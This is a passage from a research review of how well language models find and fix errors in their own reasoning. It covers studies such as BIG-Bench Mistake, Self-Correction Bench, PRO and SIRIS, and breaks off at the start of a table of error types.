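The models could usually answer the question about the new image but often failed to notice the change. The "Thinking" models, which write longer chains, did worst. Their results were about the same whether the researchers inserted the sentence or swapped the image where the model itself had written a similar one. Doubling the weight that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave to the image raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

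*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same image pairs to find out what models rely on instead. Deleting the observations and deductions from the old chain raised the share of right answers by about 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. In the ticket problem, this would mean the written statement "The board shows $17" matters more than the $59.50 at the end.

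They then prevented five Qwen models from using the old chain when working out a new answer. The share of answers matching the new image rose from 35% to 54%, and the share matching the old image fell from 39% to 4%. Merely prompting the models to start afresh did not reliably improve the results. This result is hard to reconcile with the large gains after a user's request in the other experiment. The exact form of the request may matter.

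Each of these experiments favours one explanation by design. Shi, Yang and colleagues chose differences that people could reliably see, and the models could usually answer questions about either image. Wu and colleagues selected questions that models had already failed to answer from the image. Neither shows how many ordinary misreadings a model could correct by looking again. To find out, researchers could start a new conversation with the image but without the old chain, and ask the model again about each detail it misread.

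Tian and colleagues similarly stopped models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. They counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier point. They report that 32.35% of perception errors were recoverable, but also say that most perception errors were. That would make sense if 32.35% is instead a share of all Vision-R1's failures, in which case about 59% of its perception errors would be recoverable.

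In these cases, Vision-R1 may have read the image correctly at first and gone wrong later. But it also had many chances to guess the right answer. Ten independent guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 94% of the time, though successive answers from one chain are not fully independent.

Tian and colleagues also found that Vision-R1 paid less attention to the image as its reasoning chain grew longer. When they showed the image again at four points in the chain, attention to it rose sharply, but average accuracy across their models and benchmarks was only about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Unless the repeated images also caused new errors, the models must have kept most of their misreadings after seeing the image again.

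## BIG-Bench Mistake: finding the first error and fixing it

Earlier experiments usually treated self-correction as a single process, so their results didn't show whether a model had missed an error or had failed to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding and fixing separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). In one test, they asked models to locate the first error in a chain. In the other, they used the error's true location to restart the chain just before the error and measured how often the model then reached the right answer.

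### Five tasks with clear-cut errors

Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 reasoning chains written by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model. The five tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of nested brackets (the Dyck languages task). Tyen and colleagues chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on and in which anyone could recognise a mistake. PaLM 2 wrote one short step at a time, so nobody had to divide the chains into steps afterwards.

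In one chain, PaLM 2 has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The first three steps are right, but step 4 leaves "hypochlorite" out of the ordering. Step 5 still gives the correct answer, with all four words in the right order. Annotators marked step 4 as the first error.

For each task except the bracket task, people labelled 300 chains, of which 255 had a wrong final answer and 45 a right one. At least three annotators read each chain and stopped at the first wrong step, and the majority decided the label. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was between 0.979 and 0.998. A program labelled the 986 bracket chains by comparing each step with the step the fixed format required.

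This agreement is much higher than in ProcessBench, so disputed labels can't explain a model's low score on BIG-Bench Mistake. The tradeoff is that the tasks are artificial, as Tyen and colleagues acknowledge.

A model scored a point only if it named the exact step with the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none. The researchers tested three prompts: one question about the whole chain, a yes-or-no question about each step, and a request to reason about each step before answering yes or no. GPT-4 did best, averaging 52.9% across the five tasks when it answered yes or no for each step. PaLM 2 Unicorn's best average was 24.7%.

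GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how it was asked. When it reasoned about each step instead of answering yes or no, its accuracy on the swapped objects rose from 65% to 91%, but its accuracy on logical deduction fell from 68% to 10%. It also raised more false alarms, accepting only 14% of the error-free bracket chains, compared with 98% when it was asked about the whole chain. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra question gives the model another chance to report an error. A single score from this test is therefore a poor measure of the best a model can do.

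### Restarting from the wrong step

Tyen and colleagues call their correction procedure backtracking. It works like this:

1. PaLM 2 writes a chain at temperature 0, which means that it always picks the likeliest next word.
2. The researchers look up the label for that chain. If there is no error, they keep the chain as it is.
3. If the first error is in step N, they delete that step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then writes a new step N from the original prompt and the steps before N, this time at temperature 1, which makes its choices more random.
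4. The new step is often identical to the old one, so PaLM 2 writes eight versions and the researchers use one that differs.
5. PaLM 2 writes the rest of the chain at temperature 0.

In the ticket problem, the solver who wrote 3 × 6 = 16 would keep the adults' $24, discard the bad multiplication and the total, and write the second step again. PaLM 2 is given neither its wrong step nor any message that it made a mistake. The experiment therefore tests whether it can continue correctly from a correct start, which is easier than repairing a chain that is still in its context. Models in the swapped-image experiments also did better when the researchers kept them from using their old chain.

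For comparison, Tyen and colleagues repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen location. The table shows how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
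| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Restarting from the true error location corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random one. The advantage was largest on the bracket task, where the chains are longest and a random location rarely matches the error. A random location can also help if it comes before the error, because PaLM 2 then rewrites everything from there on, including the wrong step.

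Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. Their results show that knowing the location helps, but also that correcting a located mistake is a second bottleneck. Even with the true location, PaLM 2 left 56% of wrong answers uncorrected on its best task and 82% on arithmetic and brackets. It had only one retry, and it could make a new error later in the chain. On arithmetic, 255 chains had wrong answers but annotators found an error in only 238, so backtracking left at least 17 wrong answers untouched. The experiment also didn't compare backtracking with solving each problem again from the start, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the location and how much from having a second try.

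When backtracking is given the true error location, it can turn a right answer wrong only if the chain contains an error, as in the word-sorting example. Annotators found errors in 266 of the 300 word-sorting chains. If these include all 255 chains with wrong answers, only 11 flawed chains reached right answers, and backtracking made five of those answers wrong.

Whether backtracking raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the swapped-objects task, backtracking would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The 92.8% is probably too low, because they assume that a model with 99% accuracy would reach right answers through flawed chains as often as PaLM 2 did.

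They also simulated an imperfect error finder that gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. They judged backtracking effective for most tasks once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time, a higher accuracy than GPT-4 achieved. This threshold is loose, though, because on three of the five tasks, even backtracking from a random location corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled.

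Finally, they trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, to find errors in four tasks at a time and tested it on the remaining one. When PaLM 2 Unicorn answered a single question about the whole chain, Otter beat it on four of the five tasks. Against Unicorn's best result from any of the three ways of asking, Otter was ahead on three tasks and well behind on two. Training can evidently improve a model's ability to find errors, although Otter never exceeded 38%.

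Later researchers have changed both parts of this procedure. The GSM8K-Complex study gave models hints based on their own guesses about where the error was, and *InT* replaces the wrong step during training.

### Finding the error with the solution at hand

A model might fail to locate an error because it can't solve the problem. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this by giving six models the reference solution. The models had to name the first wrong step in 1,002 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and 2,077 from PRM800K, which has harder problems and longer solutions. Every solution contained an error, so the models didn't have to decide whether there was one.

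In a third condition, the model first rewrote the reference solution to follow the wrong solution's method, with as few changes as possible. It then used this corrected version to look for the error. The table shows how often four of the models found the right step.

| Model | GSM8K, no help | GSM8K, reference | GSM8K, corrected version | PRM800K, no help | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected version |
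|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Random guessing would find 18.3% of the errors on GSM8K and 9.5% on PRM800K. The reference solution helped most models, but they still missed more than a third of the errors in grade-school problems.

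A corrected version of a wrong solution can be more useful than the reference solution, as one problem shows. A space station has three identical cylinders and 72 rooms. Each cylinder contains 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the question asks for the total number of kitchens. The reference solution divides 72 by 3, subtracts the other rooms to get 5, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The wrong solution sets up an equation for the kitchens in one cylinder, correctly gets 5, and gives that as the total. Its first five steps are right but look nothing like the reference solution. The corrected version repeats those five steps and then multiplies by 3, which makes it easy to see that the wrong solution left out the multiplication.

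Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve math problems, did worse with the corrected versions because its corrections were often bad. One problem asks for Matt's present age, given that in five years James will be 35 and Matt will be twice James's age. A wrong solution writes Matt's present age as x and sets 2(x + 5) = 35. Qwen changed this to x + 5 = 35/2, which is the same mistake, and then changed numbers in later steps until it reached the right answer, 65. Qwen solved the problem easily on its own.

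Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's solution, so the low scores don't come mainly from a lack of mathematical ability. Scores rose with corrected versions, which suggests that part of the difficulty is matching two solutions that use different approaches, and a better prompt can reduce that difficulty.

Some of the misses may be defensible, since ProcessBench's experts also disagreed about the exact step where the first error occurred in many grade-school solutions. Newer models do better, at least on easy problems. In a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 located 81% of the first errors in ProcessBench's GSM8K part after reading each chain once. The Hard2Verify results show that the problem remains on harder material.

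### Errors that show only later

Srivatsa and colleagues also compared the steps that models chose as the first error with the steps where it actually occurred. For calculation and unit conversion errors, the models' wrong choices were not consistently too early or too late. When the solver had misunderstood the question, models tended to choose a step well after the true one. A misunderstanding can produce several steps that look reasonable before an obvious inconsistency appears.

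Wang and colleagues' method, PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin), tries to solve the problem that an error can originate in one step but only show up in a later one. A language model compares a step with what comes before it (the incoming check) and with the next step (the outgoing check). PRO rejects a step that fails the incoming check and marks a "mismatch" if the step passes that check but fails the outgoing one.

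With the misread price board, a forward checker without the photograph flags a problem only when it reaches the child's fare of $6, but PRO marks a mismatch one step earlier, at $17. The mismatch may disappear once the reasoning is spelled out, so PRO divides the two conflicting steps into smaller pieces and checks them again before looking for the source of the error. If the mismatch persists, the model lists up to five steps where the error could have started. It rewrites each one, checks whether the new version fits with what comes before and after, and uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

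Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about the checks. The first is that using both checks never flags the first suspicious step later than using the incoming check alone, and sometimes flags it earlier, because a second check can only add suspicious steps. For example, if every step passes the incoming check and one fails the outgoing check, the incoming check alone finds nothing.

The second theorem is that no method can always find this first suspicious step from the incoming checks alone. The proof uses two chains whose steps all pass the incoming check. The first step of one chain fails the outgoing check, while the other chain has no failures. A method that uses only the incoming results must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

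Both theorems follow almost directly from the definitions. They concern where an error becomes visible, so they don't show that PRO finds where it began. A perfect incoming check would reject the first error, because that step is by definition wrong given the problem and the correct steps before it. The outgoing check is useful because real checkers miss errors or lack information, such as the photograph.

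Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a ten-year-old boy who has recently developed diabetes. Step 2 of the chain makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible statements about genes and immune cells, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV, a rival method that checks only forwards, identified step 5 as the first error, while PRO correctly identified step 2. But the furosemide mistake looks more like a separate error than a consequence of step 2. If so, GoV missed the first error and found the second.

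The table compares the two methods on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and on MedReason, a set of 450 medical reasoning chains, half of which contain a planted error.

| Test | Model used as checker | First errors located, GoV | First errors located, PRO | Correct chains accepted, GoV | Correct chains accepted, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
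| ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 76.8% | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| ProcessBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| ProcessBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 80.4% | 72.4% |
| MedReason | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| MedReason | Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

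PRO made little difference on grade-school mathematics, where it helped DeepSeek-V3.2 locate only two more of the 207 errors. In the medical chains, the models located considerably more errors with PRO, but three of the four also rejected 8 to 11 percentage points more of the correct chains, so part of the gain may come from greater strictness. The exception was Llama 3.3, which located more than twice as many errors and rejected few additional correct chains.

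Better evidence for the gap itself comes from an arithmetic task whose length Wang and colleagues could vary. With Llama 3.3 as the checker, GoV scored 99.4% and PRO 98.4% on the shortest problems, but on the longest GoV scored 46.6% and PRO 56.5%. One would expect this result if errors can spread further in longer chains before they show.

Removing the final choice among possible origins reduced the share of ProcessBench errors that Qwen2.5-32B located from 68.1% to 44.9%. The model did better, at 56.3%, when the outgoing check and the finer division were removed as well. The step where a problem becomes visible is evidently a poor guess at where it began. PRO involves no training, so its gains come from asking the same model more and different questions. The models could find some errors that a forward check had missed, but only when prompted to look back at earlier steps.

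### Errors in a model's own text

Models may also overlook an error because it is in their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected the answer when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model stopped without correcting it.

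Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is 0% if a model recovers from its own errors as often as from the user's, and 100% if it recovers only from the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. On GSM8K problems with a planted error, these models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was the user's and 18.3% when it was their own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

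Tsui repeated the test on some of the BIG-Bench Mistake chains. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.1% of the problems with swapped objects when the faulty chain came from the user, but 12.7% when the chain was presented as its own. The model wasn't told where the error was in either case, but it could answer without finding the error by solving the problem again. The main obstacle for this model on this task was getting it to reconsider at all.

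The two conditions differ in the text's position in the conversation as well as its authorship. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can naturally stop after giving its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences.

Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The models clearly could solve these problems and needed only a small prompt to do so.

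Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training models to follow instructions, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models also showed little or no blind spot.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning chains reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, although most of the chains were not about mathematics. On the GSM8K problems, accuracy after the model's own error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, this fall makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was.

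In another experiment, Tsui compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) when the error was its own with those when the error was the user's. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised the model's accuracy after its own errors from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. How a model represents the speaker therefore affects whether it corrects the error, at least in the two small models Tsui examined.

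Planted errors favour this explanation, because the model could easily avoid many of them. Tsui also collected real errors from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. In the remaining cases, presenting the error as the user's wasn't enough, and many of these problems may have been too hard for the models.

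In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the model continued without objecting. They then copied the claim word for word into a message from the user, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory, and explicitly told the model to audit its reasoning. In the control condition, the model got the same instruction but no copy.

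On 30 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim 16.7% of the time in the control condition and 70.0% of the time when the copy was in memory. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7%. At least one of the labels produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

Chen and colleagues call this the explicit-correction rate, but it measures how often the model names the false claim and rejects it. Qwen's final answers were right 76.7% of the time without the copy and 80.0% with it. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The models had usually worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. A model may therefore be able to correct an error without reporting it, and getting it to report the error doesn't necessarily improve its answers.

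The copy also draws attention to the false claim, so the researchers tested whether repetition alone explained the effect. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%, and they attribute most of the remaining effect to the label on the message. But in another control, a system message with a meaningless tag in place of the word "memory" produced a rate of 30.0%, no better than putting the claim in plain brackets. The wording of the tag seems to matter at least as much as the role of the message.

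The gain from the memory label also depended on how the instruction was worded, ranging from 6.7 to 53.3 points across five wordings. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the false claim in all 57 of its trials, with or without a copy. This fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect on final answers in a test that had a different set-up and used problems Qwen had already solved. Qwen adopted a false claim 83.3% of the time when it came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from a user, a tool or memory. When the prompt told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate for memory rose from 3.3% to 70%.

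## Four tests of which kinds of error get corrected

Models may correct some kinds of error more readily than others, but four studies that report results by error type seem at first to disagree about arithmetic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that calculation errors were the hardest for models to find and fix. *CyberCorrect* corrected arithmetic errors more often than any other type. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, attribute a quarter of successful corrections to catching calculation errors. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, attribute only 3.5% of failed corrections to computational errors.

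The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Errors to correct | Models | Result by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,800 planted errors in school and exam mathematics | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and nine others | Correction rate |
| *CyberCorrect* | Errors on 440 reasoning tasks, most with a planted error | GPT-4 | Correction rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | The models' own errors in college materials science | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three others | Share of successful corrections |
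| Tie and colleagues | Failed corrections on science and mathematics problems | Eleven in the benchmark, including GPT-4o | Share of failed corrections |

### Noticing a slip and redoing a sum

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 take correct solutions and change one step in each, using a rule for one of nine error types. Later steps followed from the changed one. A calculation error changed only the result of a calculation, so that 168 ÷ 3 became 55 instead of 56. A context value error replaced a number given in the question with a wrong one, such as a speed of 20 miles per hour instead of 10. There were 100 errors of each type in GSM8K problems and another 100 of each in problems from MathQA, a harder set.

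The models had to judge whether a solution was right and, if not, supply a corrected one. Six general-purpose models corrected 18.8% of calculation errors on average, compared with 32.8% of all errors. Some of the six could hardly do the task, so GPT-4's results are more informative. The table shows GPT-4's results on GSM8K for six of the nine error types.

| Planted error | Noticed | Corrected | Corrected, as a share of those noticed |
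|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 59% | 58% | 98% |
| Missing step | 92% | 85% | 92% |
| Invented information | 93% | 86% | 92% |
| Unit conversion | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Wrong operator | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Wrong value from the question | 99% | 96% | 97% |

GPT-4 corrected 58 of the 59 calculation errors it detected, so its low score came almost entirely from the 41 it missed. On MathQA, it corrected about 88% of both the calculation errors and the wrong values it detected, but it again detected far fewer of the calculation errors.

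A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues prepared 50 solutions, each with a calculation error and a wrong value in the same step. GPT-4 noticed a problem in all 50 and corrected 48. The wrong value evidently prompted it to rework the solution, which also fixed the calculation error.

A model can spot a wrong value by comparing it with the text of the question, but it can spot a wrong sum only by redoing it. GPT-4 apparently didn't redo every sum when it read a solution, although it could do them.

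*CyberCorrect* has GPT-4 solve the problem five times and checks how far the answers agree, so it relies less on a model spotting the error as it reads. Independent attempts are unlikely to repeat a random slip, so disagreement between them can expose an error that a reader would miss. The system also asks GPT-4 how confident it is in each step and whether each step follows from the one before. If it finds an arithmetic error, it tells GPT-4 to recompute a particular step and show every operation. Calculation errors can therefore be the easiest type to correct in *CyberCorrect*, even though they were the hardest to notice in the other study.

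This doesn't explain the result from MathDebugger, where GPT-4o corrected fewer computing errors than logic errors although it had been told that every answer was wrong. Some of those computing errors came from long derivations, which may be hard to redo, whereas GPT-4 could easily redo the sums that Li and colleagues altered.

### How firm *CyberCorrect*'s rates are

GPT-4 wrote *CyberCorrect*'s tasks, which include 120 planted errors of each type and 80 chains without an error. Two people checked the labels and agreed well (kappa = 0.79).

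The correction rates of 78.3% for arithmetic errors, 65.0% for logic gaps and 54.2% for premise errors match 94, 78 and 65 corrections out of 120. But the correction procedure starts with GPT-4 writing its own answer, and GPT-4 got 58.4% of the tasks right before any correction. That leaves about 183 wrong answers, or roughly 60 per type if they were evenly spread. The difference between the rates for arithmetic errors and logic gaps is unlikely to be chance with 120 cases per type, but it could be with 60. The difference between arithmetic and premise errors is unlikely to be chance with either number.

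The system also has to identify an error's type before it can choose a repair instruction. On 100 tasks with human labels, it identified the right type 84.3% of the time, doing best on arithmetic errors and worst on premise errors. Some premise errors may therefore have gone uncorrected because GPT-4 received the wrong instruction. The premise category is also narrower than its name suggests. The paper's example, the assumption that water always boils at 100°C, is a false background fact rather than a misread question.

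Models tend to label too many errors as calculation errors. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify the errors planted in GSM8K, it labeled 336 of 593 wrong-operator errors as calculation errors. The same tendency may explain why *CyberCorrect* diagnosed the wrongly added discounts as arithmetic errors. Any study that lets a model assign error types may overstate the number of calculation errors.

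### What naming the type adds

Li and colleagues report that telling models the error type improved correction accuracy by 47.9% on average. This is a relative increase, from an average of 33.2% to 49.1% across six models, or about 16 percentage points. The rise is about 14 points when compared with the paper's other prompt without a type label.

Gemini Pro accounts for more than half of this gain. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.7% or 24.8% without the label, depending on the prompt, to 84.4% with it. GPT-4's rose only from 90.1% to 92.2%, and LLaMA-2-7B's from 6.7% to 7.1%.

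Gemini Pro had accepted most of the flawed solutions as correct. A prompt that names the type of error also reveals that there is one, which probably helped Gemini more than the type itself. That would also explain why the label added so little in MathDebugger, where the models already had the information that the answer was wrong. The picture problems in MMErroR are an exception, because the type and the location both reveal that an error exists, yet the type helped the strongest models more.

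*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* tests a prompt that lists likely errors before the model starts, such as overlooking a condition in the problem or using a theorem without checking that it applies. On 4,300 problems from MATH, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from an average of 1,111 to 1,079. Qwen3-32B's fell from 692 to 443, but a prompt that mentioned only logic and problem understanding reduced them to 474. The researchers didn't classify the remaining errors, so it isn't clear whether the kinds named in the prompt became rarer.

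### A share of successes is not a success rate

Zhang and colleagues tested five models that don't write long reasoning chains before answering: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and then revised it. Successful revisions mainly corrected formula errors (28.6%), calculation errors (25.1%), conceptual errors (24.2%) and reading errors (15.2%).

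The models may simply have made more formula errors than reading errors, so these percentages don't show that they were better at fixing formula errors. The next table uses invented counts to show how misleading such shares can be.

| Error type (invented counts) | Wrong answers | Corrected | Correction rate | Share of successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
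| Calculation | 80 | 48 | 60% | 48% | 16% |
| Reading | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Formula errors make up the largest share of successes, although this model corrects calculation errors at more than twice the rate. Reading errors have the lowest correction rate but make up the smallest share of failures because there are few of them.

The same problem affects the failed corrections that Tie and colleagues classified on MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest categories were logical oversights (32.9%) and factual inaccuracies (22.0%), followed by over-reliance on tools (14.6%), ambiguous output (14.2%) and misunderstood context (10.8%). Computational errors made up only 3.5%, which could mean that models corrected nearly all their calculation errors or that they made hardly any.

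Some of these categories describe faults in the correction method rather than the original mistake. Over-reliance on tools means too many calls to outside services, and a factual inaccuracy means the method retrieved outdated or incorrect evidence. Neither has to be present in the first answer, so even if the missing totals were available, the shares wouldn't give a correction rate for each type of first error.

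Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that self-correction didn't reliably fix calculation errors. They had a language model classify wrong answers by their first error, and self-correction didn't consistently reduce errors in any category. Having the five models write and run Python code reduced numerical errors in all of them. It also raised overall accuracy for four, while GPT-4.1's stayed almost the same.

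### The right answers that a second pass spoils

In the materials science test, self-correction turned 342 right answers into wrong ones and only 233 wrong answers into right ones. The published accuracies imply that the five models began with about 3,450 right answers and 1,670 wrong ones, so they corrected about 14% of their wrong answers and made about 10% of their right ones wrong. At those rates, self-correction raises accuracy only when fewer than about 58% of a model's first answers are right, and these models started at about 67%.

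In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model criticised a correct solution and then changed it to match the criticism. Needless changes to rounding or precision caused another 8.7%, and new calculation errors caused 6.9%. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually just repeated it. The net loss was largest on easy questions, at 2.6%, and smallest on hard ones, at 1.1%, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

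Tie and colleagues found a better balance for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the answers it reviewed came from several models. Claude fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones when it checked drafts by writing and answering questions. When it searched for outside evidence, it fixed 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones.

The gain still depends on the starting accuracy. At the rates measured for Claude, the question-writing method would raise accuracy on GPQA from 32% to 51% but would barely change an accuracy of 88% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

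More recent models often gain from reviewing their answers, but some still change many right answers to wrong ones. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models choose between four designs for a computer system that runs language models. The models could consult a simulator's source code and predictions, but the researchers had introduced a flaw into the simulator. Its recommendation was still right in half of the 58 problems and wrong in the other half. After choosing, the model reviewed its choice, without feedback on whether it was right, and named any limitation of the simulator that it thought mattered.

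Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong choices fixed | Right choices spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 of 21 | 1 of 153 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 of 37 | 1 of 137 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 of 72 | 9 of 102 | 116 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 of 80 | 4 of 94 | 110 |
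| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 of 85 | 10 of 89 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 of 85 | 15 of 89 | 91 |

On review, the 13 models corrected 179 wrong choices and changed 50 right ones to wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 31 of its corrections on problems where it had first accepted a bad recommendation, and all ten of its new errors by abandoning a good one. The review seems to have made it more likely to reject the simulator's recommendations, which helped on the half of the problems where they were bad and hurt on the half where they were good. GPT-5.6 Terra changed in the same way but gained only two right choices overall.

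The review also gave the models a chance to read files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered part of the simulator's code in only 4% of its first turns, but had read it in 80% of its conversations by the end. Many of its corrections may therefore have come from new evidence rather than from rethinking its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had read that code before their first choice in nearly every conversation, so their corrections are better evidence that reconsidering helps. But Hwang and colleagues didn't compare the review with a fresh second attempt, which might have produced similar gains.

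*SIRIS* shows that a model can notice a problem and still choose the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the simulator's flaw in 112 of its 174 responses and still chose the wrong design in 33 of them. After noticing the flaw, it had to work out whether the flaw changed which design was best. GPT-4 corrected almost every planted calculation error it noticed in the GSM8K problems, because it only had to redo the sum. *SIRIS* doesn't classify the errors in the models' reasoning, so it gives no correction rates by type.

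## The GSM8K-Complex study: do stronger models make errors that are harder to correct?

If models can easily fix calculation errors but not wrong setups, a strong model that makes few calculation errors may correct a smaller share of its mistakes than a weak one. Yin Li proposed this in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, first released in December 2025, after testing DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 GSM8K problems.

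Li calls this set GSM8K-Complex. A problem qualified if it met at least two of three conditions: a question longer than 100 characters, at least four calculations in the solution, or at least three different operations in the solution. The ticket problem would meet all three, so the "complex" problems are still grade-school arithmetic.

Each model answered every problem once, at temperature 0, and then went through four tests on its wrong answers:

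- **Detection:** the model judged whether its solution was correct.
- **Correction without a hint:** the model had to check each step and correct any errors.
- **Correction with a hint:** the model received the location of the first error, according to its own earlier guess.
- **Repeated attempts:** the model checked and re-solved the problem in up to three rounds.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected, no hint | Corrected, with hint | Corrected, repeated attempts |
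|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) | 114 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) | 90 (60.8%) |

DeepSeek was by far the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors without a hint. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and explains it with the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in setup or logic, that are harder to correct. The evidence for the hypothesis is the mix of error types.

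| Error type | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
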